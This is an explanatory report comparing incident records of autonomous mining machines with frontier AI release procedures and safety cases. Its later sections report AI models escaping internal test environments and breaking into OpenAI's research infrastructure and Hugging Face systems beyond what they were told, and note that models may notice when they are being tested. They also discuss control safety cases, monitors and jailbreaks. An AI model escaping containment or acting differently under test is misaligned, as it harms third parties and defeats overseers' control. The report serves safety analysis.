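An incident after release can reveal that an assumption in the safety case was wrong. The most detailed public record comes from Western Australia, where the mining regulator published short summaries of incidents from January 2010 to May 2021. Among these, Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 61 incidents that involved automated equipment, 53 with haul trucks and eight with drill rigs.

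The most common incidents were the 18 already mentioned, in which a vehicle with a driver entered a driverless truck's path. Seven of them ended in collisions. Trucks lost traction on wet roads ten times, and another ten incidents began with the failure of a mechanical or electrical part. At least one incident could easily have been worse with a driver on board. Lightning struck an unloaded truck, a tyre exploded, and the blast damaged the cab.

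Drivers in an autonomous zone can see each truck's assigned path on a screen, and several of the 18 encounters involved that screen. One night, a light tower shone at a water cart's windscreen, so the driver relied on the map display, misread the truck's position and stopped 3 metres from it. A screen mounted between the front seats, out of the normal line of sight, distracted another driver.

In January 2018, a driver crossed an intersection less than 10 metres from a truck that had braked to avoid a collision, and didn't report it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver was relying on the truck to stop.

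The screen is part of the autonomous system, so the manufacturer's release decision should cover it too. The manufacturer should test whether a pickup's driver can tell where the truck is going, as well as whether the truck can detect the pickup.

### When the software doesn't match the ground

The best-documented early collision happened in August 2014 at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine. During a night shift, the control room directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. The driver of an oncoming water cart didn't know the truck was about to turn, and the two vehicles collided.

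The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time. The cart's driver had minor injuries, and the truck was significantly damaged. The cart had a screen for monitoring the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going.

The assumption that everyone in the zone knew about every route in the software was wrong. This mainly concerns the mine's decision to open a new road, and the regulator criticised how the mine managed such changes. But a manufacturer could also design the software to keep a new intersection closed until someone at the site confirms that the signs are up.

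A drill rig showed the same weakness in May 2018. Someone had entered its new geofence boundary incorrectly, so the geofence didn't stop it from driving past a line of cones into an area where people were working. Workers called the control room, and the rig stopped about 15 metres from a drill with an operator.

The site changed several times in one shift at Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales. According to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), the mine's dozers pushed rock along parallel slots. A remote operator made the first push in each slot, and the dozer then repeated it by itself up to 12 times. Behind the slots, an excavator with a driver cleaned up the rock face. A long heap of earth was supposed to separate the excavator from the dozers.

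On 27 May 2019, the excavator driver came back from lunch believing that all three dozers had moved to the southern end, but one was still working in slot 16, to the north. The heap the driver had seen behind that slot in the morning was gone. The excavator was moving into the slot when the dozer reversed and hit it.

The dozer pushed the 120-tonne excavator about 1.5 metres sideways, then hit it repeatedly while trying to reach its programmed position. It stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact, and only because its tracks had been slipping for five seconds, which the software treated as a fault. The driver was unhurt but couldn't get out safely because the collision had damaged the ladder.

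A trainee under instruction was supervising the dozers and had just switched to another machine to find a fault. The dozer in slot 16 appeared only in small images at the side of the screen. The excavator's positioning system was separate from the dozers' and had been disabled by a damaged sensor, so neither the dozers nor their operator had the excavator's position.

The mine had identified collision avoidance as a possible safeguard for vehicles with drivers, but considered it not reasonably practicable. By early October, about four months after the collision, it had fitted the excavator with a system that stops any dozer within 20 metres. It also required everyone entering the zone to carry a device that can stop all the dozers within 400 metres. The mine introduced these measures so quickly that its earlier judgement looks doubtful, although the collision had given it better evidence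 of the risk.

The mine went from one semi-autonomous dozer in 2015 to four by 2018, but its risk assessment didn't cover whether more machines and more frequent moves called for more safeguards. The mine had also switched to a smaller excavator for efficiency. Investigators later noticed that its cab was at about the same height as the ripper box on the back of the dozer, so a reversing dozer could hit the cab directly.

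Most of this concerns the mine's decisions, but the 14 seconds are a question for the manufacturer. A dozer is supposed to push against heavy resistance when moving forward, but if it meets resistance while reversing to start its next push, it has probably hit something.

### Wet and slippery roads

On 16 March 2019, an unloaded driverless truck at Jimblebar lost traction in heavy rain, left its lane and collided with a loaded one. BHP called the incident "a traction event caused by a fast-moving weather system", according to Fully Loaded's *Incidents at BHP and Fortescue mines*. Nobody was in danger because both trucks were driverless, but a pickup could have been in the other lane.

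The failed assumption was that the truck would have enough grip to stay in its lane. People had to lower the speed limits when it rained, so a fast-moving storm could arrive before anyone reacted. The mine has to decide when to slow or stop its trucks, and the manufacturer has to tell the mine how much grip they need and, ideally, provide a way to measure it.

Trucks had accidents on ramps in wet conditions more than once. In May 2018, a truck slid from a wet part of a ramp onto a dry part and rolled onto its side. In February 2020, again after rain, one driverless truck ran into the back of another on a ramp.

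Braking to reach a safe state sometimes made matters worse. In July 2017, a truck going down a curved ramp at 47 km/h lost traction on a road that was probably overwatered. It slowed to 9 km/h while staying in its lane. Then it strayed from its programmed path, which triggered emergency braking, and it slid into the roadside bank.

Recent reports from Canada show that autonomous trucks are still sliding. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) for 22 to 28 December has 20 entries, six of them labelled autonomous. In five of those six, an unloaded truck slid into the oncoming lane, in one case after about 123 metres. The *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2026) for 23 February to 1 March has 24 entries, including another five slides by autonomous trucks, two of which ended in the oncoming lane.

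Haul trucks not labelled autonomous also slid in those weeks. One hit another truck in December, and an operator needed first aid for back injuries. Another slid about 150 metres in February and spun all the way round. The summaries cover only two winter weeks and don't give the number of trucks or the hours they ran, so we can't tell from them whether driverless trucks slide more often.

But ten years after the first examples in the Western Australian record, a manufacturer can no longer treat such slides as a surprise. It should include them in the residual risk it describes to every customer, along with the conditions in which the trucks should stop working.

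### Restarting after a lost connection

In the documented cases, trucks that lost their radio connection generally stopped, as they were supposed to, but were dangerous when they started again.

On 11 February 2019, a driverless truck at Christmas Creek, a Fortescue iron ore mine in Western Australia, reversed into a parked truck. According to press details that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, the driverless truck had stopped when it lost its connection. When the connection returned, its lidar detected the parked truck and it stayed where it was, but then it reversed.

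The incident disproved the assumption that a restarted truck would not move towards an obstacle it had already detected. The manufacturer is mainly responsible for that assumption, because a mine can't inspect or rewrite the restart software. The public accounts don't explain why the truck moved, so other manufacturers can't tell whether their trucks might do the same.

WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes an incident on 29 December 2019 that endangered people on foot. A trailer providing wireless coverage had failed, and two trucks had stopped. Staff believed that the trucks had lost their connection and couldn't resume, so they sent two operators to drive them away manually.

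In fact, the trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost their connections, and the system was holding the trucks back with a protective "bubble". Staff deactivated those vehicles one by one, and after the last one the bubble disappeared and the trucks resumed their previous commands. The trucks sounded their horns twice and drove forward as the operators were about to board. One operator climbed into the cab and took control, while the other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

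The trucks were in "exception" mode, in which they wait for a problem to clear, rather than "suspended". A truck stands still in both modes, and someone walking up to it can tell them apart only by the indicator lights. The operators didn't check the lights and assumed that a stopped truck was safe. The mine was responsible for the boarding procedure and for letting staff override a critical safeguard, while the manufacturer was responsible for modes that were easy to confuse and a truck that couldn't detect a person about to board.

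The trucks would have passed a test of whether they resumed work after the bubble disappeared. Engineers could have found this hazard only by asking who might be standing beside the truck at that moment, and why.

Queensland had a similar incident in August 2023. RSHQ's *Incident periodical* (2023), from the state's mine safety regulator, describes how an excavator operator put the bucket on the ground and left the cab during a communications outage. As the operator returned to the cab, the connection came back and a driverless truck began reversing towards the excavator. The operator couldn't move the boom out of the way in time, and the truck damaged it. The operator was uninjured.

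*Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, identifies the site as Goonyella, a coal mine run by BHP Mitsubishi Alliance. More than two years earlier, the Western Australian regulator had published its lessons about restarts and people on foot. RSHQ now asked mines whether they had an alarm before start-up and required radio contact with everyone on the circuit.

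A manufacturer could require someone to confirm that the area is clear before any truck moves after an outage. If outages are frequent, though, staff might start to confirm out of habit. The regulator in Western Australia suspected that earlier communication problems had already made people less alert to the hazards. A better network would reduce the number of confirmations, so the two measures work best together.

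### "Not the result of any failure"

Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said that the Christmas Creek collision was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system, and that the company's trucks had travelled more than 24.7 million kilometres since 2012. According to *Not so autonomous*, she said this within days of the collision, while the company was still investigating.

She may have been right in the narrow sense that every part of the truck did what its designers intended, but it is hard to see how the system worked if the truck reversed into an obstacle it had already detected. Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that there was clearly some kind of error involving communications between the truck and the control room.

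Engineers who analysed the July 2017 slide found that the truck had "operated as designed". After the Goonyella collision, Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines, Jacques le Roux, said that the equipment had no defects. He made the mine operator responsible for working with manufacturers on safeguards such as proximity detection. A union representative called the collision "a failure in safety systems" and wanted the law to include clear guidelines on restarting machines.

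Both can be right about Goonyella, because a system can be unsafe even when none of its parts is broken. The mine could have required radio contact before a restart, but such a procedure protects only the mines that adopt it. The manufacturer can protect every customer by changing its restart software.

Broken parts played a role in some of these cases. A failed trailer set off the December 2019 incident, and a damaged sensor helped hide the excavator at Wilpinjong. The ten part failures in the Western Australian record also show why reliability targets matter. Usually, though, a failed part created danger only when people also misunderstood what a machine was doing or the system lacked information about where those people were.

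The distinction affects the release decision because a manufacturer may count only equipment defects when it updates its failure rates. It would then leave out the water cart, the slide in the rain and the truck at Goonyella, and its next safety case would overstate the machine's safety. A more useful rule is to count every time the machine did something that the safety case had ruled out, whichever part or person was at fault.

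Applying even this rule requires care in defining the system's boundary. At Rio Tinto's Brockman 4 mine, a loaded autonomous truck moved while an electrical technician was working on it and crushed an empty pickup. AMSJ's *Haul truck runs over light vehicle* reports that the autonomous system was believed not to have caused the movement. That may be correct, but the technician was there to maintain an autonomous truck, so the incident counts if the truck's safety case covers maintenance, as it should.

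### What mines report and regulators publish

The public sees only a small part of what goes wrong. In New South Wales, mines must report collisions, unintended movements and failures to stop. Elsewhere the rules differ, and mines also record many incidents that they don't have to report. At Jimblebar, staff recorded 432 incidents with driverless trucks over about four years. The Western Australian summaries contain 53 truck incidents for the whole state over more than 11 years, about an eighth of Jimblebar's total.

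Regulators publish only part of what they receive. In August 2023, Queensland's coal mines reported 202 high-potential incidents and eight serious accidents, but the periodical that described the Goonyella incident covered eight topics. Western Australia's public summary of the Christmas Creek collision is a single sentence that doesn't mention the network. The state's summaries of drill-rig collisions typically don't explain why obstacle avoidance failed, which is what another manufacturer would most want to know.

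British Columbia publishes incident entries quickly, but they are usually a sentence or two long and don't name the mine. Mine managers there must also report the total hours their employees worked each year. Those hours are a sensible basis for injury rates, but a driverless truck adds no employee hours. To calculate how often such trucks slide, the province would also need the hours the trucks operated.

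The doctoral thesis *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020) was the first evaluation of its kind, and it did not appear until 12 years after the first commercial driverless trucks started work.

Without an official account of an incident, the public may have to choose between the accounts of interested parties. The union at BHP's Escondida copper mine in Chile said that a driverless truck had hit a shovel on 25 August 2025 and that another had overturned a week earlier. BHP replied that one of the incidents had happened in March, according to Mining.com's *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* (2025). BHP was still investigating the shovel collision internally and said that nobody had been exposed to danger. A month before the union's statement, the company had announced the full rollout of 33 autonomous trucks and eight drills in the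 part of the mine where the incidents happened. The causes matter more because of that rollout, but neither side's statement explains them.

The response to the Wilpinjong incident is the best example of a better approach. The NSW Resources Regulator sent inspectors the next morning, and its preliminary assessment found no material breaches of safety law. It then chose a *causal investigation*, which examines what caused an incident and why safeguards failed, rather than collecting evidence for a prosecution.

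An independent facilitator led the analysis, and the team included people from the mine and the regulator, along with worker representatives. They worked backwards from the collision through four layers: missing or failed defences, people's actions, working conditions, and the organisation's decisions. They traced the cause from an excavator in the wrong slot to a missing heap of earth, and then to a risk assessment that hadn't been updated to match the fleet.

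The regulator issued preliminary information in four weeks and the full report in about four months. The Western Australian report on the moving trucks came out nearly 17 months after the incident. Thousands more machines, often with the same weakness, may enter service during a delay that long.

The common term "no-blame" can be misleading for such investigations, since the Wilpinjong report lists individual mistakes, such as supervisors not noticing that the heap was missing. Staff may speak more freely when nobody is collecting evidence against them, though that probably depends on whether they trust the regulator and their employer. The method would be inappropriate where someone had knowingly put workers in danger.

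Equipment manufacturers also took part, according to Australia's Mining Monthly, but most of the listed causes concern the mine, and none explains why the dozer could keep pushing for so long. If an investigation is meant to inform the next release decision, investigators should look for changes the manufacturer could make as persistently as they look for changes the mine could make.

### Deaths, and the missing farm and forest record

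None of these public records includes a death caused by a driverless machine. That is encouraging, because these machines could easily kill someone, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

The published cases come mainly from Australia and British Columbia. In 2023, Haight and Burgess-Limerick could get detailed incident information only from Australian authorities. But about two-thirds of the world's autonomous haul trucks are now in China. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* that CiDi alone has more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China.

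If the 1,841 trucks outside China each run as many hours as a truck in the example fleet, together they run about 11 million hours a year. If any death there would also become public, a year with no reported deaths would, by the 3/n rule, rule out only rates above about one death per 3.7 million hours, or one every 12 years in the example fleet. That barely rules out the more dangerous version of the example mine, which has one death every ten years. Several years without a death would be stronger evidence, but earlier years add less because the fleets were smaller and the trucks have since changed.

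Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries from semi-automated underground loaders, which they attribute partly to keeping everyone out of the zone where the machines operate. But they also learned of cases in which someone activated a machine in a closed-off area while people were working in another part of it.

Trucks with drivers still kill people. On 24 July 2026, a haul truck and a pickup collided at Peak Downs, a Queensland coal mine, killing the pickup's passenger. The haul truck had a driver, who was uninjured, according to RSHQ's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026). In the first eight months of 2023, Queensland's coal mines reported 25 collisions or unplanned movements involving a "microsleep", a danger that driverless trucks remove. But the Peak Downs collision involved the same kinds of vehicle as many of the near misses in the autonomous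 zones, so one of those near misses could also have been fatal.

There is hardly any public record of incidents involving autonomous farm and forest machines. California's advisory committee found almost no data on injuries from autonomous tractors. Autonomous forwarders are still prototypes, so few incidents would be expected even if every one became public. A near miss on a family farm, such as a tractor stopping a metre from a child, may be recorded only in the tractor's computer.

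Manufacturers of these machines therefore have to learn mostly from incidents at mines. The restart cases are probably the most useful, because a farmer can start John Deere's tractor from a phone. If the tractor has stopped because straw is blocking the tool, someone may be behind it clearing the straw, where the farmer can't see them on the screen.

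## What frontier AI developers could borrow

Frontier AI developers also have written procedures for deciding whether to release a model. A truck manufacturer starts from hazards, while AI developers mostly start from a model's abilities and ask which would be dangerous if someone misused them or no one supervised the model.

### How developers decide on a release

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, and was listed as current on 2 December, requires safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. One such threshold is reached when a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises safeguards that include *classifiers* (software that screens requests and answers for dangerous content) and constant attempts to find ways round them.

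Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if it rests largely on *marginal risk*, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

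Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In February 2026, the company replaced that commitment with plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and recommendations for the whole industry that it won't promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace of development. ALARP doesn't allow this argument, since a truck manufacturer can't justify leaving out a safeguard by pointing to rivals that do the same.

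The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model with *High* capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with *Critical* capability could open new ones. The framework bars OpenAI from deploying a High model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and it requires such safeguards for a Critical model during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

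The same framework did not yet specify the safeguards for Critical models, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the company's first Critical model, which can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was therefore revising its acceptance criteria when it already had the model, which is when a developer is most tempted to fit the criteria to the model.

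It is also unclear how strong the internal reviewers are. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company prepares a safety case, and an internal governance body reviews it before the public launch. Google publishes the framework and reports on its main models. Of the three companies, Google comes closest to using the machine industry's vocabulary, though its own employees judge the safety case.

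The law requires developers to have criteria for acceptable risk but mostly lets them choose those criteria. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, developers define measurable risk tiers, add a safety margin, and go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. They must justify their choices to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework with their thresholds and safeguards, report on each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. It sets no maximum risk. The code and SB 53 resemble ISO 17757, which requires risk to be "acceptable" but doesn't give a number.

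### A release on hold

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Its classifiers against misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also restricted internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. At the same time, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks to training the company's next model.

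The hold is a real refusal, like a test manager's when a truck stops too late. It also concerns a specific safeguard, so the company knows what to fix. But in that passage Amodei doesn't state the standard or how far short of it the classifiers fell. If Anthropic resumes releases, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the classifiers improved or the company lowered the standard.

Some people outside a developer's management may be able to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes making embedded evaluators a legal requirement and letting the government block releases. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) supports both ideas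 but expects disputes over what to block, because the science of risk assessment is still weak.

Anthropic's refusal did not hurt its shares that day; they rose about 7% after the essay appeared, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But one morning's trading is weak evidence of how a long hold would affect the company. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling even six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

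### Earlier proposals to borrow

The idea of learning from older industries predates most of these procedures. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reviewed ten techniques that AI developers could adopt, including STPA, the method that starts with how a system is controlled. Koessler and Schuett thought the techniques would not be enough for catastrophic risks, but that developers had no good reason to skip them.

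*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds. The system may be unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls may prevent it from causing one, or it may be trustworthy even though it could cause one. With very advanced systems, people may have to rely on AI advisers that have earned their trust. The paper also suggests that regulators read a "risk case" arguing the opposite side, which would partly answer Leveson's objection that safety cases confirm what their writers believe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets out the parts a safety case needs: an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope.

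Later proposals were more specific. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by using software tools) working inside an AI company wouldn't leak sensitive data. A red team, people who play the attacker, builds a version of the agent that tries to leak data and tests whether the controls stop it. The argument holds only if the red team tried hard enough, the controls work as well in real use as in the test, and the developers extrapolate cautiously from one to the other.

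By August 2026, Anthropic was publishing something similar about its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues from eight numbered claims that the risk from misalignment, meaning models with aims their developer didn't intend, is acceptable. It concludes that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" from four other claims, each of which supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". This requires the four lines of evidence to be fairly independent, just as two brake channels help only if one fault can't disable both. One limitation Anthropic lists could be such a shared fault, since models may notice more often than the company believes that they are being tested.

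Lifland objects to letting safety cases set the pace of AI development and prefers limits on the computing power used for AI research. The objection is strongest when a safety case must cover a whole generation of models, and weaker for a single company's limited-access product, where people can test many of the claims directly.

Less has been written about ALARP. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, criticised a draft rule that would have required developers of high-risk AI to reduce risk "as far as possible". They preferred a reasonableness test that takes costs into account, which is close to ALARP. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed setting a limit on acceptable risk, then using it to set thresholds for capabilities, which are easier to measure than risk.

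Under ALARP, a developer would have to justify leaving out a cheap safeguard, however useful its model was. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic explains whether a model's benefits justify its risks. A very useful model could pass that test even if the company had left out such a safeguard.

Some of the costs are already public. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. An inspector could reasonably ask OpenAI's rivals why they can't afford the same. Developers would have to weigh these costs against the expected harm, which is much harder to estimate for a catastrophe than for a haul truck accident.

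### Conditions of use and who accepts them

A manufacturer sells its truck for stated speeds, slopes and roads, whereas AI developers publish usage policies that mainly list prohibited uses. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) goes a little further, adding clearer requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance, and new controls for when its model Claude takes physical actions autonomously.

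AI developers could describe the conditions in which they have evidence that a model works safely, which a list of forbidden uses doesn't show. For an agent, they could state which tools it had during testing, how long it worked without supervision, what it could access and who was watching. If the tests lasted eight hours, a customer that wanted to let the agent work for three days would know that this was outside the tested range.

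Software could enforce some of these limits, as it does in John Deere's tractor, which won't run autonomously without an acceptable field boundary. An agent could be stopped after eight hours or blocked from starting while its monitoring is off. This approach would suit agents better than general chat services, whose users can ask about anything.

Stated conditions are useful only if someone agrees to meet them. In mining, the operator writes its own safety case and responds to each of the manufacturer's conditions. Anthropic's Risk Report contains much of what an AI developer's safety case would need, but its argument about misalignment focuses on the company's own use of its models, where Anthropic is both developer and operator.

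OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers, the services that host models, the organisations that offer them to users, and the users themselves to secure the systems they control. This division of responsibility is a good start, but the parties also have to tell each other what they have assumed. If the developer assumed in testing that a person approves every change, the customer needs to be told so in writing before it switches approval off.

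It could make sense to require a safety case from businesses that give agents access to payments, medical records or industrial equipment, but requiring one from everyone who uses a chatbot would be unreasonable. Small businesses would need a standard form because, like most farmers, they have little time for safety engineering.

### Numbers for safeguards and for stages

Developers publish some measurable targets. According to the Japanese news outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction.

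This works like a stopping distance. If 1,000 agents each take one action every 5 seconds, they take 7,000 more actions in 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds start when someone gives the instruction, so they don't include the time needed to notice the problem. If that takes 10 minutes, the agents take 127,000 actions in total, only 7,000 of them after the instruction. A useful target would cover the whole time from the first dangerous action to the stop, as it does for a truck.

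In February 2026, Anthropic set a target for testing its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. It wanted an internal method to find *jailbreaks* (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find them through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers.

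That result is good evidence about the search, but it doesn't show how many jailbreaks remain. The overlap between the two searches could help estimate that number. Suppose the automated system finds 40 jailbreaks and the outsiders find 30, with 20 in common. The system found 20 of the outsiders' 30, which suggests that it finds about two-thirds of all jailbreaks, so there are about 60 in total. Together the searches found 50, which leaves about 10. The true number is probably higher, because jailbreaks that are hard to find in one search tend to be hard to find in the other.

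For each safeguard, a developer could publish the target, the test, the result and the deadline for repeating the test. A classifier that blocks all 3,000 independent dangerous requests in a test probably misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests like those. Just as testing a dummy in one posture gives little evidence about other postures, this result gives little evidence about kinds of request that nobody tried.

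Developers also release models in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, and Anthropic's restricted internal use of a frontier model served a similar purpose. When a mine commissions its trucks, each stage ends with an agreed test, which is a stronger safeguard than ending on a set date. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable, but the wait will reduce risk mainly if staff use the time for tests the model can fail.

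AI developers can gather this kind of evidence much faster than manufacturers can. Suppose 1,000 early customers each give an agent 100 tasks a day. After 30 days they have given it 3 million tasks, and if none led to a serious failure, that is enough to rule out a serious failure rate above one in a million tasks. The example fleet needs ten years to run 3 million hours. But a month without reported failures is good evidence only if the customers would notice a failure and if they resemble the people who will get the model next. Carefully chosen early customers are unlikely to include anyone planning a cyberattack.

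### Updates that look small

The mine in the earlier example had to lower a speed limit after an update meant only to reduce needless stops. AI developers face the same problem whenever they adjust a model's training, standing instructions or classifiers.

Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a new risk analysis between Risk Reports mainly when a model is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks. The company also promises to track and report noteworthy changes to its safeguards, generally in the next Risk Report. A model that is no more capable but asks for permission less often might not trigger a new analysis, even though a customer who relied on those requests would be less safe.

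To borrow the mining practice, developers would have to send customers release notes describing changes in a model's behaviour, including any that made it worse at something. Customers would rerun their own tests before switching to the new version. Many developers already make this possible by letting business customers stay on a specific version of a model, but they eventually withdraw old versions. If developers guaranteed a period when both versions were available, customers would have time to test the new one and could switch back if it caused trouble.

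Rolling back to an older model also means restoring the conditions it ran under. If a customer gave the new model wider access because it seemed more careful, the old model must not get that access after the rollback.

### Incidents with AI agents

OpenAI has published its own account of the most prominent incident of 2026, in which its models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal tests of hacking ability. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the full risk.

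The closest mining case to the OpenAI incident is probably the drill rig with the incorrect geofence. In both cases, people relied on a boundary that failed, but the rig stopped in time, while OpenAI's agents reached another company's systems.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this account, which names the other company and describes the test conditions. The shortest public summaries of mining incidents give less detail, but a regulator decides what to publish in them. OpenAI investigated its own models and summarises the findings in a document in which it also argues for its preferred policies. The account may still be right, but readers have nothing comparable to the Wilpinjong report to check it against.

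An independently led team like the one at Wilpinjong could ask why OpenAI tested models with reduced safeguards in an environment from which they could reach outside systems, who approved the test, and what earlier warnings the company had. Hugging Face, as the injured party, would have a representative on the team. The team would need access to logs and staff, and a promise that it could publish its findings without the developer's approval.

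Other developers would benefit most from publication. Johnson reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their internal test environments during the summer. The restart at Goonyella showed that publication alone isn't enough, so a regulator would also have to ask each developer what it had changed in response.

### A coding agent in one company

The first four practices are easiest to combine in a product with limited access. A hypothetical company, with invented numbers, runs a booking system for dental clinics. Its 200 engineers give a coding agent a total of 1,000 tasks every working day, or 250,000 a year. The hazard is a change that goes beyond the agent's assignment and exposes patients' records.

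The top claim is that such a change is acceptably unlikely to reach the live system and do harm. The AI developer and the company each supply part of the argument:

| Claim | Evidence | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 task in 1,000 produces such a change | 3,000 realistic test tasks without one | Developer |
| The monitor flags at least 9 in 10 of these changes | 30 planted changes, all flagged | Developer, then the company on its own code |
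| Engineers catch about 4 in 5 of those the monitor misses | 50 planted changes, 40 caught | Company |
| The agent can't open live patient records itself | Access settings, attempted logins | Company |
| The company can undo a bad change within an hour | Monthly drills | Company |

The developer's claims hold only if the company uses the tested version of the model, keeps the monitor on and withholds the passwords to the live system. The agent also may not edit the monitor's settings, and an engineer must approve every change. Each engineer may review no more than five changes a day, so 200 engineers are just enough for 1,000 tasks a day.

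If the first three claims are only just true, the company can expect:

250,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 5 harmful changes a year

The multiplication is valid only if the engineers' tests used the kind of change that the monitor misses. If the tests used obvious changes, the engineers will do worse than 4 in 5 in practice.

Suppose the agent is popular and the company triples its use without hiring anyone. Each engineer now reviews 15 changes a day and, in a hurry, misses half of the harmful ones the monitor let through. The expected number of harmful changes that get past both rises from 5 to about 38 a year, although the model hasn't changed. Wilpinjong made a similar mistake when it added dozers. The limit of five reviews a day exists to prevent this, so the company should reopen its safety case if engineers exceed it.

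The company can also borrow ALARP to judge the remaining five. Suppose a second reviewer for any code that handles patient records would cost £300,000 a year and stop four of them, and each does £50,000 of harm, mostly to patients. The second reviewer would prevent £200,000 of harm, so the cost is 1.5 times the benefit. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company would reject the measure, but with a disproportion factor of 3, it should adopt it. British safety law doesn't apply this test to leaked records, so the company would be applying it voluntarily.

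The head of security decides whether to sign the company's safety case. Once it is signed, the company checks the developer's main claim against the monitor's log every day. If the agent makes one bad change in 1,000 tasks, as the developer claims, the monitor should flag about 19 a month. If it flags 100 in the first month, the claim is false at this company, even if no record has leaked. The company should then suspend the agent or restrict it to code that never touches patient data. It should also tell the developer, because other customers may be relying on the same claim.

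## Where the comparison with frontier AI fails

The coding agent at the dental software company is an easy case, because it does one kind of work for one customer that can say what harm it fears. But developers sell most frontier models to almost anyone for almost any purpose, which makes several steps in the truck manufacturer's method much harder and a few unworkable.

### One job or almost any job

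A manufacturer begins its risk assessment of a haul truck by stating what the truck is for, which is carrying rock along mapped roads in a closed zone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that frontier AI developers struggle with even this step, because what a general model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect and what other software surrounds it. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

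The list of hazards is harder to complete for frontier AI, too. Engineers can trace a vehicle's brake test back to the risk of hitting a mechanic on the ramp, but no one can trace a test of an AI model to a use nobody thought of. It is also unclear which harms belong on the list. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) asks whether a model with a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides.

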